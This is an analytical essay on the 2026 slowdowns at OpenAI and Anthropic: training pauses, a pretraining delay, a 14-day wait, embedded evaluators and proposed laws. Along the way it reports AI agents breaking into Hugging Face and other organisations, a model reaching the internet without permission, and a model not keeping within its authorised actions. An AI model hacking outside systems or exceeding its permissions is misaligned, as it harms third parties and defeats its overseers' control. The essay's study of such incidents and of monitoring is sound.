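
Two events led to OpenAI's summer pauses. In July, OpenAI found that its agents, AI models that carry out tasks with software tools, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, it concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its internal safety policy. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), that policy already committed OpenAI to pausing development at this level while it worked on safeguards.

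OpenAI says that right after the Hugging Face attack it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each type of work before allowing it to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer while researchers did smaller runs to see how the models behaved. One could reasonably count these measures as one slowdown or three.

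Fortune reports that OpenAI had paused parts of AI development in response to safety problems for the first time. But OpenAI had already stopped its staff from using one model that worked on tasks for long periods, because the model behaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* that OpenAI had restored limited access by 22 July.

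On 30 July Anthropic also disclosed that its AI system, Claude, had hacked three organisations during tests, which staff discovered by reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. At the end of August Anthropic said it had halted outside hacking tests and had paused riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

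### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI's second training pause began after a model in training gained access to the internet without permission. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the start of the pause to 2 September, but IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* gives 20 September and cites OpenAI's own report. The later date is almost certainly right. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI has said that it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start on 20 September. The "2" was probably a typo for "20".

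Reports also differ on the cause. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. OpenAI's own report attributes the pause to the incident of 20 September, which was separate from the agents' behaviour on government websites.

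OpenAI at first stopped only the affected training run, then later extended the pause to all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. The 11 days therefore seem to run from the first stop, and the wider pause may have lasted only about six days. OpenAI permanently stopped training the model involved in the incident.

Before ending the pause, OpenAI required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to test its defences again by attacking them. It could do both without waiting for anyone else, like the officials in Amsterdam and Singapore who stopped data centres until they had written new rules. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the pause, OpenAI's teams of test agents also found unknown flaws in its systems, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other organisations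 use.

Outsiders had less say in whether the work was good enough. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour by AI, reported in October that an earlier review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the fixes.

During the pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version of Astra that it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. Shelving the model kept it from the public but did not by itself stop OpenAI from training others.

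### A delay without an incident

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for AI companies to slow down enough to work safely, but rejected a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He expects powerful AI to bring great benefits, does not want authoritarian states to build it first, and believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

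Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks because it had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it then had. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. Pretraining should begin in January and a release would come later, although some news reports said that the release had been postponed to January.

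Security here mainly means stopping thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had also set up restricted computing clusters and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

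OpenAI's training pauses and Anthropic's summer pauses had followed incidents. Amodei said that the November delay followed neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had happened. If he is right, the delay may be the best evidence in the record that AI companies have become more willing to slow down. But Anthropic had also held back Mythos earlier in the year because of what the model could do, so acting before an accident was not entirely new to it. Anthropic also made the November decision at a tense time, a few months after its own models had broken into three organisations and just after OpenAI's second pause.

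Anthropic also announced that after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei presents the wait as a small first step towards a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. He wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

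The effect of such a wait depends on how much better the new model is than the old one, which researchers can go on using. If the new model would make research *r* times as fast, a wait of *W* days costs

W(1 − 1/r)

days of progress. The values of *r* below are invented.

| Research speed with the new model | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 60-day wait | Cost of a 90-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
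| 10% faster | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8.2 days |
| 50% faster | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October and estimated that AI capability on clearly defined tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI. That gain probably built up over several models, so any single new model would usually add less. The 14-day wait may therefore set progress back by only a few days for each model. A legal wait would slow progress more as each new model became more useful to researchers, which is also when the danger of a runaway process would be greatest.

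The 14-day wait may still be useful as practice. Anthropic exempts research on alignment, security and safety, so its managers will have to decide which projects qualify for the exemption. Regulators would have to make the same decisions if a law required a slowdown.

### Could anyone outside tell?

Critics replied within hours that nobody could check the delay. The technology newsletter Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see the day training starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough.

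Anthropic had already told investors, in a share-sale prospectus filed on 26 October, that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month". It listed the delay among the risks to the business. Five weeks later, after the shares had begun trading, Amodei publicly presented the delay as an example of responsible conduct.

StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage about the delay on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and readers there raised similar doubts. One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. This is a serious possibility. Pretraining was expected to take only a small share of the leading companies' computing power by late 2026, so a company could delay it and keep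 most of its chips busy.

The prospectus is also the best evidence against the claim that nothing happened. A false statement to investors can bring lawsuits and penalties, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably postponed something. Another LessWrong reader thought that an employee would expose the company if the delay were a cover for racing ahead. A third argued that Anthropic would be foolish to sacrifice people's trust for a small gain, at least until it was within months of building superintelligence. These arguments make an outright lie unlikely, but they do little to show that the delay changed much, because a company can honestly postpone a training run and lose almost nothing.

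Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In a note to his essay, he adds that smaller-scale work continues and will recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. Customers noticed no interruption. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and released two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The transfer of staff is a more convincing sign that the delay set Anthropic back. Engineers who move from building models to securing them are not available for the next model, and their colleagues would probably notice if the transfers were not real.

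The hold on Mythos appears to have set its developer back more than the six-week slowdown did. Amodei wrote in October that holding the model back from February to June had probably used up much of a several-month lead. Tech Trenches calls it suspicious that the six-week slowdown received far more publicity than the four-month hold.

Critics also cited the rise in Anthropic's shares on 30 November. Reports put it at between 7% and 11%, depending mostly on what time of day they checked the price.

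| Source | Rise | Share price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tech Trenches, morning | About 7% | Not given |
| Financial Times, through a Greek news site | 8% | $99 |
| Profile, 1:04 p.m. in New York | 11.4% | $102.34 |

The Financial Times figure comes from HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026). Both quoted prices imply that the shares closed at about $92 on the previous trading day, so the reports are consistent and the price was still climbing.

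The rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay. They could have read about it in October. MSCI, a company that compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the end of that day, which forced funds that follow those indexes to buy its shares. The price was also swinging widely and had already risen by about a quarter from a low of $73.85 on 25 November. Still, investors did not treat a six-week delay as a disaster, so an executive considering another short delay has one less reason to fear the stock market.

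An outsider could check the next delay fairly easily. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have much the same access to the company as employees. An evaluator could compare the training schedule with records of computing use and publish the dates, and could also check the 14-day wait. Amodei suggests that an evaluator might judge which research is exempt, but Tech Trenches notes that he does not say anyone will check whether staff observe the wait.

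### Traces of one pause in the next

OpenAI's procedures are the clearest sign that one AI pause can affect the next. During the summer overhaul, OpenAI extended its monitoring of models and set a time limit for responding to alarms. If an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These changes make further pauses more likely by design, although most would be small and brief.

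The rule applies to reinforcement learning and testing with tools for all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. A requirement like this continues after the pause ends and is itself a small slowdown.

In September OpenAI also relied on a safety case, a written argument that an activity is safe given certain assumptions. The safety case for the affected training run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and OpenAI said it stopped because its controls had failed. Halting had been an emergency measure in July, but by 18 November OpenAI required safety cases and, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, presented both its training pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra as parts of how it paces development.

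OpenAI would probably have written many of these rules without pausing. It told reporters in August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the attack had made them more urgent. Its models were getting better at hacking, so it needed stricter monitoring whether or not it stopped training. The pause may have helped engineers do the work sooner, because for two weeks nobody was waiting for a training run to finish.

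The second pause also covered more than the first and ended a little sooner. In the summer OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning on some models, while in September it stopped nearly everything involving its most capable ones. The September pause may have ended sooner because staff had practice, having recently rebuilt the systems they now had to check. But the job was also smaller, because it concerned one known gap, while the summer overhaul had covered OpenAI's whole research operation.

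OpenAI may also have needed a second pause because the first did not fix the problem. It spent the summer strengthening its defences, and within weeks a model got past them. Repeated pauses can therefore mean that a company has learned to pause or that pausing has not helped enough, and both may be true here.

OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops and new problems emerge, according to the Los Angeles Times. This is the closest thing to a public statement that one pause will lead to another, but OpenAI bases its expectation on new problems and does not claim that the earlier pauses made later ones easier.

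There is also little sign of the opposite effect. OpenAI complained in August of "great cost and delays to frontier research", yet it stopped again the following month. Anthropic lost much of its lead by holding back Mythos and still delayed its next model. If these setbacks had used up either company's willingness to slow down, we would expect to have seen more resistance by the autumn. However, there may have been strong resistance inside the companies that stayed private, and there would be no public record of a pause that executives considered and rejected.

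Anthropic's change of mind between June and November is harder to explain. In June it thought that stopping alone was nearly pointless, but in the autumn it delayed training alone. A LessWrong reader suggested that OpenAI's own safety problems had delayed OpenAI by about as much, and that Chinese companies were falling behind because American companies had made their models harder to copy. On this view, OpenAI's pauses made Anthropic's delay less risky. Amodei does not give this as a reason, and OpenAI's two training pauses add up to less than four weeks, though its largest run waited longer. The idea is still plausible, because a company risks less by stopping when a rival has also stopped, even if the rival did so for its own reasons.

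Written pledges to pause predict little about whether a company will slow down. OpenAI paused under a policy that committed it to doing so, but Anthropic deleted its commitment and then delayed training nine months later. Two companies are too few to show how much such promises matter, but Anthropic's record suggests that executives can drop a promise to pause when it becomes a burden and still choose to slow down later.

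### Causes that the slowdowns shared

Most of the sequence would make sense even if no pause had affected another. Models became much more capable during 2026, especially at hacking, and the companies tested them on tasks that could do real damage if something went wrong. KTVU lists disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic in July, Meta in August and Google in September, all involving models that had hacked outside organisations. Companies also have more reason to protect the weights of more capable models, and Anthropic cited protecting weights as one reason for its delay.

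The timing fits this explanation well. The 2023 letter produced no pause when the danger was mostly hypothetical. Once models had broken into real organisations, two companies stopped work within weeks. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still described the Hugging Face attack in September as the most severe event the company had seen, and that attack came before any of OpenAI's training pauses.

Google, by contrast, kept releasing models after an incident of its own. Its Gemini model had hacked into three companies during a test in May, which Google disclosed in September after questions from the Wall Street Journal. On 30 September, while OpenAI's training was still paused, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, with limited access at first. So an incident alone does not make a company pause. OpenAI may have stopped because its incidents were worse, because its policy required it, or because it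 had stopped before. Only the last would be path dependence, and no public evidence distinguishes it from the other two.

Share sales are another possible common cause, though they could either encourage or discourage a slowdown, because a company about to sell shares wants to look both safe and fast-growing. Anthropic's initial share sale was the largest on record, raising $81 billion. Tech Trenches lists warnings by AI companies since 2019 and observes that those of 2026 repeatedly came close to a product launch or a financing event, but it admits it can't prove that anyone timed them. There were so many launches and so much fundraising in 2026 that almost any announcement would have fallen near one or the other.

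Expected regulation may matter more. Lotz notes that by the end of November, political control in Washington was about to shift and calls for restrictions on AI were growing. A company that expects a law has reason to adopt the rules it wants the law to contain. The flu researchers who paused in 2012 also worried that the government might act first. Amodei's proposed rules would also be easier on Anthropic than on a smaller company trying to reach the frontier, since inspections and a 60-day wait cost a rich company a smaller share of its money.

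All these causes grew stronger during the same few months, so it is very hard to attribute the later slowdowns to the earlier ones, except where a particular rule or procedure carried over from one to the next.

### Rivals, evaluators and governments

Amodei thinks good practices spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a company that pauses could make its rivals more willing to pause by attracting the researchers they want to hire.

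Embedded evaluators are the best example so far of one company's promise spreading to others. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them, and Altman soon promised that OpenAI would match this. Later that month, several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that encouraged similar steps.

The practice spread only partly. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz praises both commitments but reports that companies have not given evaluators everything employees can see, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that required tests and risk reports will restrain a company that wants to follow only the letter of the rules. Accepting an evaluator is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than stopping work, so rivals may accept evaluators without stopping work.

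OpenAI's response to Anthropic's delay fits that pattern. On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a statement called "People must remain in control of the future". They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. According to Tech Trenches, they set no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement.

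Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed common limits a week earlier, also without stating a threshold. By the end of November, leaders of both companies wanted joint restraint, but neither company had promised to stop at a point that others could identify in advance.

Mowshowitz also points out that Amodei's main objection to a pause, that authoritarian states might build AI first, counts against pausing alone but much less against a pause that includes those states. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that everyone joined. The answer matters for later slowdowns because companies that object only to pausing alone could accept a joint pause once governments arranged one.

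Governments have not come close to arranging a slowdown. In September President Trump and President Xi agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety, and the two countries set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither promised to slow down. Trump said soon afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay there. OpenAI had paused training twice by then, with no visible effect on his position.

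The chances in Congress are harder to judge. In October the press obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. It would have let only the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It contained no speed limit. Anthony Cimino, who heads Anthropic's federal affairs team, explained that ideas such as pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into law (quoted in thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

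Six weeks later Amodei proposed a much stronger law. It would let regulators block companies from training a model or using it internally, as well as from releasing it, and let states adopt stricter rules. Anthropic can try out parts of the plan before Congress acts, and it has already begun working with embedded evaluators. If staff record which projects they delayed during the 14-day wait, which they exempted and what they argued about, legislators could use that record to write the longer wait. Without it, Congress would have little more than Anthropic's word that it had waited.
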